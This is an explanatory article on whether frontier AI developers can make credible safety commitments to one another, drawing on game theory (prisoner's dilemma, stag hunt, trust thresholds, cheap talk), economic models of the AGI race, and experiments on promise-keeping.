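# Can AI developers earn each other's trust by how they act? Credible commitments in the AI industry

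## AI developers and the problem of believable promises

A credible commitment is a promise that others have good reason to believe will be kept, even when the promiser would gain by breaking it. The idea comes from the study of bargaining, where people often fail to reach agreements that would suit both sides, because neither can rely on the other's word. It matters to the AI industry because the companies building the most capable systems compete closely, and careful work on safety can slow a company down. OpenAI wrote in *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) that developers are more likely to take proper precautions if they are confident that their competitors will do the same. That confidence might come from a company's conduct, the values it professes, outsiders who inspect its work, or laws that punish it for breaking its word.

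### The companies and what they race for

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. In December 2026 two American companies lead: Anthropic, with its Claude models, and OpenAI, with GPT. According to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), their newest releases, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, hold the top two places on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI compiles this index by combining many tests into one scale. Google is close behind with Gemini. SpaceX became a developer by merging with Elon Musk's company xAI. *Release of GPT-Live and Grok 4.5 shows boundaries of the new AI* (Hess, 2026) covered SpaceX's latest model that July. *四位掌权者，四种命运* ("Four Leaders, Four Fates", 钛媒体, August 2026), a Chinese portrait of the American industry, names xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google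 as the country's four AI giants. Meta also trains large models.

Chinese developers such as DeepSeek are some months behind. Many of them release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A Mozilla report puts these models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In cybersecurity specifically, Mantell and Stewart (2026) estimate in *The Epoch Brief* of October 23 that the best open-weight model matches the best closed models from six or seven months earlier.

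In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, the technology columnist Siegler (2026) lists the prizes AI developers are competing for: artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can), AI that improves itself, talent, the best models, and sometimes just the best test scores. Money is also a prize, and it helps developers win the others. Anthropic, SpaceX and OpenAI all moved toward selling shares to the public in 2026 to raise more capital for the race, according to AsiaOne's *AI companies are barreling toward huge Wall Street debuts* (2026).

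Leads at the top are short-lived. Mantell and Stewart reported in late October that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's index, and that Google's best model, at 166, was closer to them than at any time since February. On November 11, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. By the end of the month, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, had ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own benchmark.

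### Why caution costs time

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, analyzes the economics of this competition. It starts with the work that safety requires. A company that wants a safe system must curate its data, test the system, study its likely effects on society, and sometimes do new technical research before it can vouch for the result. It must also be willing to delay a release or abandon a project that fails its tests. A less careful company can put the same staff and time into making its system more capable.

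The delay hurts most where being first is valuable. A company that moves early can patent its methods or keep them secret, win customers who then find it inconvenient to switch, and secure scarce hardware and researchers. OpenAI gives the hypothetical case of a company that releases a high-performing image-recognition model before its engineers have finished testing it in real-world conditions, because it fears that a competitor will take the market.

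In a "race to the bottom" on safety, one company reduces its testing to move faster. Its expected position relative to its rivals improves, so they have reason to reduce their testing too. Once all of them have done so, their relative positions are roughly the same as before, but their products are riskier.

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they have not fallen into a general race of this sort. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make established industries pay for their safety failures. In 2019 they judged these pressures to be weaker for AI. Buyers cannot assess the safety of a neural network, much as airline passengers cannot assess a plane's software. Much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product, and a large enough disaster would cost more than the company could pay.

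The argument depends on a real advantage in coming first, and the same researchers concede that there may not be one. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and in some markets they do better. The researchers therefore present their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic scenarios. The position in late 2026 could ease the problem or make it worse. A lead is worth less if rivals can catch up within months. But Askell and colleagues also argue that the problem is worse when the front-runners are close, because a company gains more by cutting corners when that is enough to put it ahead.

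### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

A race to the bottom is a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each party believes it will do better by not cooperating. Here, cooperating means only taking proper precautions, so developers can still compete over everything else. Some collective action problems benefit the public. In a price war, for example, the companies would all like the war to stop, but their customers gain from the lower prices.

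Game theorists, who study decisions whose results depend on what others decide, have two standard models of the problem. Suppose two companies, A and B, are each deciding whether to test their next AI system fully or rush it out. The models differ in how each company ranks the four possible results. The table gives A's ranking, and B's is the same with the roles reversed.

| Result | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
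|---|---|---|
| A rushes, B is careful | Best for A | Second |
| Both are careful | Second | Best for A |
| Both rush | Third | Third |
| A is careful, B rushes | Worst for A | Worst for A |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by rushing whatever B does, because A can overtake B if B is careful and needs to keep up if B rushes. B reasons the same way, so both rush and get their third-best outcome, when they could have had their second-best by both being careful. More confidence that B will be careful would not change A's decision, since A's best outcome is to rush while B is careful.

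The stag hunt takes its name from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if all of them stay at their posts, while any one of them can leave to catch a hare alone. In this game, A most wants both companies to be careful, and it rushes only if it fears that B will. If both are careful or both are rushing, neither has a reason to change. Which outcome they reach depends on what each expects of the other, so trust alone can be enough to make both careful.

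Askell and colleagues worded their definition of a collective action problem to include the stag hunt. An older definition, which the theorist Jon Elster drew from the economist Thomas Schelling, required that each party gain by not cooperating "regardless of what others do". The stag hunt doesn't meet that condition, though the prisoner's dilemma does. They also note that the stag hunt is easier to solve, because any change in payoffs or beliefs that would fix a prisoner's dilemma would also fix a stag hunt, but not vice versa.

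It is unclear whether frontier AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Axios chose the more pessimistic model in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, published in July 2026 after more than 1,200 AI company employees signed a petition acknowledging that no lab could realistically slow down alone. But this fits a stag hunt equally well, because the company that is careful alone does worst in both games. To tell which game they are in, we would need to know whether a company would still rush if it were sure that its rivals would not.

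The answer depends on what a company's leaders want and how dangerous they believe the technology to be. Askell and colleagues mostly treat companies as if they cared only about profit. They consider this an implausible worst case, since the people who run, fund and staff these companies also care about the consequences. A company whose leaders really fear a disaster may well rank the outcomes as in the stag hunt, with mutual cooperation first. But its rivals cannot see that ranking, and a company that planned to overtake everyone would have reason to claim the same fears.

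Repetition can help. If A and B face the same choice with every new model, A may lose B's future cooperation by cheating now, so a repeated prisoner's dilemma can come to resemble a stag hunt. Very rapid progress would weaken this effect, because a company that expects one advance to settle the race has little reason to protect its reputation.

### Promises that nobody can believe

Even if both companies would be better off being careful, each may struggle to believe the other's promise to be careful. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) illustrates this difficulty with a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner, but the prisoner could then go to the police. The prisoner would gladly promise silence in exchange for freedom, but both know that a freed prisoner would have every reason to talk, so the kidnapper does not release him.

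This is a commitment problem. A promise would help everyone, but nobody believes it because the promiser will later have reason to break it. The problem comes from time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan now will no longer be the best choice when the time comes to act. Even if the prisoner's promise is sincere, the kidnapper will not believe it, because it looks the same as an insincere one and the prisoner will clearly gain by talking.

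Schelling suggests that the prisoner give the kidnapper a means of punishing him. If the prisoner has a secret that would expose him to blackmail, he can confess it; if he doesn't, he might commit a compromising act in front of the kidnapper. His promise becomes believable because he would suffer for breaking it. Contract law gives companies a similar way to make believable promises. Schelling counts the "right" to be sued among a corporation's useful privileges, since it lets a company borrow money and do business with people it might otherwise harm with impunity.

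A developer that promises to finish its safety tests before release is in something like the prisoner's position. The promise is easy to keep while rivals are far off, but harder when one of them is about to launch. A clause that OpenAI published in 2018, which Askell and colleagues quote, has the same problem. It said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI would have to keep this promise just when AGI was nearest, and the clause doesn't specify who decides whether a rival is safety-conscious, or close enough.

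Timing adds to the difficulty. If one side can bind itself first, the other can safely follow, but Schelling shows that both need enforceable promises when they must act at the same time. AI developers train their models simultaneously and mostly in private.

It can also be hard to tell whether someone has kept a promise. Schelling's examples include a voter who sells his vote in a secret ballot and a country that agrees to stimulate exports "as much as possible". In such cases the parties may have to base their agreement on something they can observe, even if it is not what they care about. Effort on safety is similarly hard to verify.

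### The forms a safety promise takes

Developers make safety promises in several forms, which differ most in who can enforce them.

- A charter sets out a company's purpose and principles. Its own leaders enforce it, unless they have also written its terms into the company's legal constitution.
- A public pledge is a promise to the public or to a government that no law requires. Courts will not normally enforce one, though staff, customers, journalists and officials can make it embarrassing to break.
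- A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The company applies the policy to itself and can rewrite it, except where a law limits its freedom to do so.
- A contract binds a company to a particular party, who can sue. That is worth something only if the courts will enforce an agreement of that kind and the company has assets to lose.
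- A statute binds every company within its scope, including those that promised nothing. Regulators and courts enforce it with fines and other penalties.

One current public pledge is the AI accord between the Trump administration and six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and the chipmaker Nvidia. The news outlet Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls it "nonbinding". On December 3, 2026, the White House announced dates for some of its terms. According to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by December 31 to monitor model safety, but only "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January. Rivals will be able to find out fairly easily whether a company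 has hired an auditor. It will be much harder for them to learn whether its models are any safer as a result, which is the difficulty Schelling saw in promises about effort.

### Three kinds of trust

When nobody can enforce a promise, the other party has to rely on trust. In writing about AI, "trust" can refer to at least three relations. Trust between developers is one company's confidence that if it is careful, another will be too. Askell and colleagues express this as a probability, so they can ask how high it must be for caution to be worthwhile (the trust threshold). The public's trust in developers is a more general belief that these companies are honest and behave responsibly. Users' trust in AI systems is about how products perform, such as whether a chatbot's answer is right or whether an AI agent will follow its instructions.

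A company can earn customers' trust in its products, or be well liked, without giving competitors reason to trust its promises. A customer may be right to rely on a company's model for bookkeeping even if a rival is right to doubt what the company says about its next training run. A well-liked company may owe its reputation to good products or good publicity, and a competitor can infer little from either about what the company will do under pressure.

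Promises of mutual caution depend on trust between developers, but public trust can give companies a reason to make and keep such promises. An accident at one company can damage confidence in the whole industry, so careful companies have a stake in how their rivals behave. OpenAI points to the American nuclear industry, which set up and paid for a private regulator after the accident at Three Mile Island. The regulator, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, evaluates plants and shares its findings among the companies that run them.

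## What it means for one developer to trust another

### Trust, reliance and assurance

A company needs to trust a rival only where it cannot yet check what the rival is doing. The sociologist Diego Gambetta (1988), in *Can we trust trust*, defines trust as the probability that one party assigns to another's taking a particular action, before it can monitor that action and in a situation where the action affects its own choice. Competing AI developers are often in this situation. Company A must decide now how long to test its next model, but it may not learn for months whether company B tested its own model properly. If B did not, A will already have fallen behind. A's trust in B is the probability A assigns to B's being careful if A is.

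This number measures how much A trusts B, but not why. The political scientist Russell Hardin argued that A trusts B when A believes that B has reason to treat A's interests as part of its own, usually because B wants their dealings to continue. Direct competitors can trust each other in this way, but only over some matters. B has a stake in whether A's precautions work, because B would suffer from a catastrophe that A caused, but it has no similar reason to want A to gain market share.

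In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance. Kant's neighbors could tell the time by his daily walk. If he had slept in one morning, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them, because they relied on his habits, not on his good will toward them. Developer A may likewise rely on developer B to be slow because B is short of chips. If B finds more chips and speeds up, A has misjudged the market. If B had promised to hold a model back until it finished its safety tests, and then released it early, A could fairly say that B had betrayed its trust.

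Assurance is confidence that rests on outside constraints, such as inspections or penalties. A company can be confident that a rival will be careful, without judging the rival's character, if it expects inspectors to catch careless companies and courts to fine them heavily.

For a decision that A makes today, an 80% chance that B will be careful is worth the same whether B is principled, short of chips or afraid of a fine. The source of A's confidence matters once circumstances change, because a chip shortage can end and a fine can become small compared with what B stands to gain. In *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) make a related objection to the economists' approach, arguing that trust is a structure of beliefs and goals and that someone who trusts must have a theory of the other party's mind. Dominic Furlong notes that the economists' account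 also assumes people can attach a probability to any future event. A developer has little basis for such an estimate when the event is a rival's decision about a system unlike any it has built before.

The probability is still the right place to start, since it is what A needs in order to choose.

### How much trust caution requires

Askell and colleagues set out a game in which two companies each decide whether to develop an AI system responsibly. Four payoffs describe A's position:

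- a, if both companies are careful
- b, if A is careful alone
- c, if A is careless alone
- d, if both are careless

These are expected values as A sees them, and they already allow for its attitude to risk. Let p be the probability that A assigns to B's being careful. A then does better by being careful if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Moving the terms around gives

p × (a − c) > (1 − p) × (d − b)

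The left side is what A gains by matching B's caution, multiplied by the chance that B is cautious. The right side is what A loses by being careful alone, multiplied by the chance that B is careless. If a is greater than c, and d is greater than b, A should be careful whenever p is above

p* = (d − b) / ((a − c) + (d − b))

This is the trust threshold. Suppose that a = 10, b = −10, c = 6 and d = 0. The game is then a stag hunt, because A does best when both are careful. The threshold is 10 / (4 + 10), or about 0.71. If A thinks B is 60% likely to be careful, being careful has an expected value of 2 and rushing has an expected value of 3.6, so A rushes. At 80%, the values are 6 and 4.8, so A is careful.

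Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make cooperation more likely. One is high trust, meaning a higher p. The other four change the payoffs, and so how much trust A needs. With these numbers, a six-point change in any one payoff happens to lower the threshold to the same level.

| Factor | Change in A's payoff | How it might come about | New threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared upside | a rises from 10 to 16 | Buyers pay more once the whole industry's products are safe | 0.50 |
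| Low exposure | b rises from −10 to −4 | Customers wait for a company that delays a release to finish its tests | 0.50 |
| Low advantage | c falls from 6 to 0 | Customers avoid a product whose maker skipped the tests | 0.50 |
| Shared downside | d falls from 0 to −6 | Companies learn that a general rush is more dangerous than they thought | 0.50 |

(A footnote by Askell and colleagues swaps b and c when it restates these directions. The table follows their inequality.)

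A penalty for carelessness lowers both of the payoffs c and d, because A would pay it whether or not B was careless too. A fine worth six points lowers the threshold from 0.71 to 0.29.

If c rises to 12 and b returns to −10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, because A's best outcome is to rush while B is careful. Even if A were certain that B would be careful, it would get 10 by being careful and 12 by rushing, so no level of trust is enough in a single round. Lowering A's exposure would not help either, because c would still be higher than a. The same six-point fine would bring c below a, turning the game into a stag hunt with a threshold of 0.50. Repeated play can have a similar effect.

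In some games, trust makes caution less likely. Suppose the worst outcome for A is that both companies rush, so A would rather be careful if B rushes (a = 10, b = 2, c = 12 and d = 0). A is then careful only if it thinks the chance that B will be careful is below 50%. Game theorists call this an anti-coordination game, and Askell and colleagues exclude it from their claim that trust helps. In a related result, *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a firm may delay entering a market so that its rivals run the risky experiment first.

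### Good intentions are not enough

In a stag hunt, fear alone can make a company rush, so trust is harder to establish than good character. Suppose A has the original payoffs, so it will be careful only if it thinks B is at least 71% likely to be careful. A is 80% sure that B is well-intentioned, but even a well-intentioned B might rush because it doubts A. If A thinks a well-intentioned B is 85% likely to be careful, and expects an ill-intentioned B to rush, the overall chance that B will be careful is 0.80 × 0.85, or 68%. That is below A's threshold, so A rushes. B may reason the same way, in which case both rush and each sees the other do what it feared.

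Askell and colleagues describe cycles of both trust and distrust. If one company visibly comes to trust another more, the other has reason to return the trust, and visible distrust spreads in the same way. They add that some forgiveness can keep one mistake or misunderstanding from starting a spiral of distrust.

When company A acts before company B, A's decision depends on how it expects B to respond. A's incentive to be careful grows with the probability that B will match A's care, and with the probability that B will match A's carelessness. If B would be careful whatever A did, A could safely be careful too in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma A could exploit B by being careless.

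The number of rivals matters too. Suppose that A has four competitors and that one careless competitor is enough to leave A with the payoff b. If each has a 0.9 chance of being careful, and their choices are independent, the chance that all four will be careful is only about 0.66. This is below the 0.71 that A needs, even though A trusts each rival a good deal.

### What models of the race assume

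The payoffs of 10 and −10 are only illustrations. Economists and philosophers have tried to derive the payoffs from the race itself, and their results depend heavily on what they assume the companies want.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where the "enmity" e measures how much the team minds losing.

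In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk. The gain and the loss balance at

s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety, if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team takes half the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, both take every precaution.

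In the two-team race at full enmity, the payoffs imply that even a team certain that its rival would take every precaution would do best to cut its own safety to about 0.82, which would raise its expected payoff from 0.50 to 0.54. This makes the race a prisoner's dilemma, but halving the enmity removes the incentive to cut safety. In this model, whether two developers can both be careful therefore depends less on what they believe about each other than on how much each minds the other's success. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims.

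*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays arrival. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work, the model rests on the assumptions that unsafe systems might cause a catastrophe that affects everyone and that firms believe being first is enormously valuable.

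More firms make this race more dangerous. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry spends more on speed and less on safety. A firm can expect to benefit from reaching AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, reaching AGI has a negative expected value, but firms still race. Dziuda explains that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether it took part or not, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on which side of the critical level the number of firms is.

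*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. It treats the decision to deploy AGI as an investment that a firm can make now or later. In what it calls the "suicide region", competition pushes firms to deploy as fast as possible at an expected loss, because a firm that comes second has no chance of controlling the result, while the first may have only a small one.

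### What one company's restraint achieves

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that even a company acting alone can slow a race of this kind by making a credible commitment. If it convinces its rivals that it will invest more in safety and move more slowly, they should slow down too, because they no longer have to move as fast to keep their chance of winning. The rivals have to believe the promise, but they don't have to share the company's values. Every firm may end up better off as a result.

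When one lab slows down, its rivals may slow down less. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs passing through a "takeoff", from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing labs take 18 months. A common limit on the share of computing power that goes to research would stretch this to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. If one lab adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so most of the benefit is lost. Their response also depends on how the prize is divided, and they may not slow down at all.

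Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario and does not offer them as forecasts. The comparison between acting alone and acting under a common rule is more informative than either figure. It suggests that a believable promise by one company is useful, but much less so than a rule that binds every company.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms adjust their speed continuously as they watch each other. Safety research advances at a fixed rate g, slower than a racing firm's top speed of 1. Whenever the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. Each firm can race, stop, or pace itself, meaning that it slows down enough for safety to keep up. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. What the firms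 do then depends on the risk of racing, which Fudenberg and Koh summarize in a single rate of disaster, λ:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), joint pacing cannot last, because either firm can gain by racing.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, joint racing and joint pacing are both stable.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable, and a firm can gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that always races.

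The middle range is close to a stag hunt. Except at the lower edge of this range, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone, because the result depends on how the other responds. In one numerical example, a leading firm that slows down against a rival that never does earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. The loss is only 1.5%, but a firm that expects its rival to keep racing will still choose to race.

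### The dispute over the prisoner's dilemma

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), considers two countries that each choose between normal development and accelerated development, which gives less priority to managing risks. If being first is worth more than the perceived harm from those risks, the countries are more likely to accelerate. If the perceived harm is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. This second case looks more like a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma, despite the report's title.

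A 2026 essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, argues the opposite from a similar setup. It too is mainly about competition between countries, but it applies the same reasoning to companies. Each side can build a superintelligent AI or refrain. If neither builds, nothing changes and both get 0. If either builds, the winner loses control of its AI with probability q, in which case both sides lose D. Otherwise the winner gains W and the loser loses W. If both build, each has an even chance of winning.

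Consider a side that is certain the other will refrain. By building, it gains W with probability 1 − q and loses D with probability q. Building is worthwhile only if (1 − q) × W is greater than q × D, which means that q must be below

W / (W + D)

The race is a prisoner's dilemma below this point and a stag hunt above it. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the point is a 10% probability of catastrophe. The essay points out that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of 10% or more. According to the essay, the people running these companies already believe that the stakes make mutual restraint possible, and the hard part is verification and assurance.

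Combining the essay's payoffs with the inequality of Askell and colleagues shows how much trust such a stag hunt requires. The threshold works out at

p* = ((1 − q) × W) / (q × D)

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a developer that puts the risk of doom at exactly 10% would have to be certain that the other will hold back before it does so itself. At 12% it would need to be 81% confident, and at 20% only 44%. Just above 10%, then, the race is technically a stag hunt, but restraint is almost as hard to justify as in a prisoner's dilemma. Two companies that agree AI is dangerous, but put the risk at 12% and 20%, would need very different amounts of trust in each other.

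A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* objected that W could be very large for an individual decision-maker, because building superintelligence soon could make the difference between dying of old age and living almost forever. For someone who values the prize that much, the crossover comes at a higher risk. The essay is also about whether to build at all, while Askell and colleagues write about whether to take proper precautions. The essay gives a careful builder and a careless one the same chance of disaster, so its result does not apply directly to a decision about how long to test a model.

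The evidence does not show which game the companies are in, and they may not all be in the same one. Developers can differ over how likely and how bad a disaster would be, and over how much they mind losing, so one company may be in a stag hunt while its rival is in a prisoner's dilemma. To decide whether to trust another developer, a company therefore has to work out which outcome the other really prefers. Since it cannot observe preferences, it has to infer them from what it can see of the other company's actions.

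### From conduct to trust

An argument that a developer's conduct gives its rivals good reason to trust it needs four premises:

1. A developer with bad intentions would not have acted as this one did.
2. The disposition behind the conduct will last as the stakes rise.
3. The developer's promises are definite enough for a breach to show.
4. Rivals can see the conduct that matters.

If all four hold, rivals can reasonably consider the developer more likely to be careful. Whether they should be careful themselves still depends on their own payoffs. A company that would rather overtake a careful rival than match its caution will not become careful because it learns that the rival is trustworthy.

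In the game, a developer has bad intentions if it would rush even when sure that everyone else would be careful. Conduct is evidence of good intentions only if a developer with bad intentions would have been less likely to act the same way. Calls for regulation may not meet this condition. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support common rules because the rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety, rather than out of public-minded restraint. Rushing is also ambiguous, since a well-intentioned developer that distrusts its rivals will rush too.

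The second premise concerns the gap between what a company does now and what it would do close to AGI. A company's c may be 6 today but 12 when a single release could decide the race. The company could then stop cooperating even if its character hasn't changed. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* identifies a similar danger even where outsiders verify research, because verification slows the race during development but makes the final stage, when one firm might break away, less stable.

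The two-by-two game is too simple for the third premise. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that real caution comes in degrees, that a company may neglect safety without deciding to, and that a vague agreement leaves no clear line between keeping it and breaking it. If rivals cannot tell whether a company has broken its promise, they learn little when nobody accuses it of doing so.

Two of the models seem to disagree about the fourth premise. Armstrong and colleagues find that information about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. In their example with two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when each team knows its own capability, and is also 67% when the teams know each other's. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. A firm whose progress stays secret until it deploys a model can race until then and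 build a lasting lead before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of risk, joint pacing can last only if this delay is short enough.

The difference comes from what the firms can do with the information. Armstrong's teams choose their level of safety once, so a team that learns it is in a close race can only respond by taking more risk. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can speed up when a rival does, and expecting this discourages them from cheating. Frontier developers are closer to Fudenberg and Koh's firms, because they release new models every few months and can change their plans as they watch each other. But a developer needs to see a rival's precautions as well as its capabilities. In Armstrong's model the danger comes from the precautions that the winning team skipped, and a company can hide those omissions more easily than a new model.

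## What stated values can show

Developers often state their values by publishing charters, signing open letters and telling interviewers how much they fear a disaster. Economists call such statements cheap talk because they require no sacrifice and bind nobody. Cheap talk can still carry information, and game theorists have worked out fairly precisely when it does.

### When cheap talk informs

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) starts with a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low. Her employer does not know, and has one job that needs high ability and another that suits low ability. If Sally would be happiest in the job that fits her, she has no reason to lie and the employer can take her word. If she wants the demanding job either way because it pays better, she will claim high ability, and the employer learns nothing from the claim. Farrell and Rabin call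 a statement self-signaling if the speaker wants others to believe it only when it is true.

Most cases lie between these two. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that a speaker with some reason to exaggerate can still inform a listener, but only vaguely. Suppose that the danger of the next generation of AI models is a number t between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Company A knows t and company B does not. B wants to be exactly as careful as t warrants, while A would like B to act as if the danger were t + b, because a slower B is good for A's business. B cannot believe a precise figure, since A would inflate it. But suppose that A says only "low" or "high", and that B takes "low" to mean a danger somewhere below a cutoff x. B then acts on the average of each range, which is x/2 for "low" and (1 + x)/2 for "high". At the cutoff itself, A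 must be indifferent between the two words, so the belief it wants B to hold has to lie halfway between those averages:

x + b = (2x + 1)/4, which gives x = 1/2 − 2b

If b is 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3, and B acts on 0.15 when A says "low" and on 0.65 when A says "high". When the true danger is 0.2, A would like B to act on 0.3. Since 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is, A truthfully says "low". Once b reaches 0.25, there is no cutoff and B can learn nothing from A.

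According to the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, talk is always uninformative when the speaker wants the listener to take the same action whatever the facts are. A developer's warnings to its rivals are therefore uninformative if it would like them to slow down however safe or dangerous the technology is.

Farrell and Rabin call a promise self-committing when the speaker would want to keep it if others believed it. In a prisoner's dilemma, "I will be careful" is not self-committing, because the speaker gains by rushing even if the other side believes the promise. It is also not self-signaling, because the speaker would like the other side to be careful whether or not the speaker plans to be.

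The stag hunt is harder to judge. In Farrell and Rabin's version, each of two hunters gets 9 if both hunt the stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 8. A promise to hunt the stag is self-committing, because a hunter who is believed gets 9 by keeping the promise and only 8 by breaking it. But a hunter who plans to hunt rabbits also wants to be believed, since that brings 8 instead of 7. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that such a promise is worthless. Farrell and Rabin see the force of his argument but suspect that talking would help the hunters a good deal.

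The same is true of the two AI companies in the earlier stag hunt. A company that rushes gets 6 if its rival is careful and 0 if its rival rushes too, so it has every reason to promise caution. In a footnote about firms that invite each other to collude, Farrell and Rabin note that the invitation becomes self-signaling if the punishment for cheating would leave the cheater worse off than if the firms had never begun to cooperate. Under a similar punishment, an AI company would lose by falsely promising caution, but its promise would be credible mainly because of the threat of punishment.

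### Experiments on promises

In laboratory experiments, people keep promises more often than this theory predicts. In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) paired anonymous participants at a Californian university for a single round of a trust game. Player A could stay out, in which case both got $5, or go in and depend on player B. B could then take $14 and leave A with nothing, or accept $10 and roll a die that gave A $12 five times out of six. If A ended up with nothing, A could not tell whether B had cheated or the die had come up wrong. They designed the game to represent hidden effort, so it is a reasonable small-scale model of one developer depending on another's unseen safety work.

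Without messages, 44% of the Bs chose to roll, compared with 67% when each B could first write a note to A. The share of pairs in which A went in and B rolled rose from 20% to 50%. Going in gives A a higher expected income than staying out only if the chance of a roll is above 50%, which was true with notes but not without them.

Charness and Dufwenberg then raised the payment for staying out to $7 each, so A needs a 70% chance that B will roll. Notes from B raised the share of Bs who rolled from 25% to 49%, still too low for A to trust B regardless of what the note said. But 83% of the Bs who promised to roll did so, compared with 16% of those who did not promise. Over both versions, the figures were 79% and 33%. Bs chose whether to promise, so part of this gap probably reflects the kind of person who makes promises. Promises would still be just as useful to A, who only needs to predict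 what B will do.

In another treatment, the As wrote the notes. This had no detectable effect on the Bs, 39% of whom rolled. People mostly kept promises they made themselves, but asking someone else to be trustworthy had little effect.

Researchers disagree about why participants kept their promises. Charness and Dufwenberg attribute it to guilt at letting down someone who is counting on them. Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises*, found that the other person's expectations could not explain the effect, and concluded that people prefer to keep their word for its own sake. Reputation does not seem to be the reason. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports that repeating the experiment under a double-blind procedure, designed to remove any worry about what an onlooker might think, produced statistically indistinguishable results.

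Reviews of many experiments also find that communication increases cooperation. Sally (1995), in *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, analyzed 35 years of published prisoner's dilemma experiments and found that a model of pure self-interest usually failed to fit the results, especially on the role of language in encouraging cooperation. Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 estimates and found that communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation, a large effect. Face-to-face discussion had a much bigger effect (1.21 standard deviations) than written messages (0.46), and communication helped more in larger groups.

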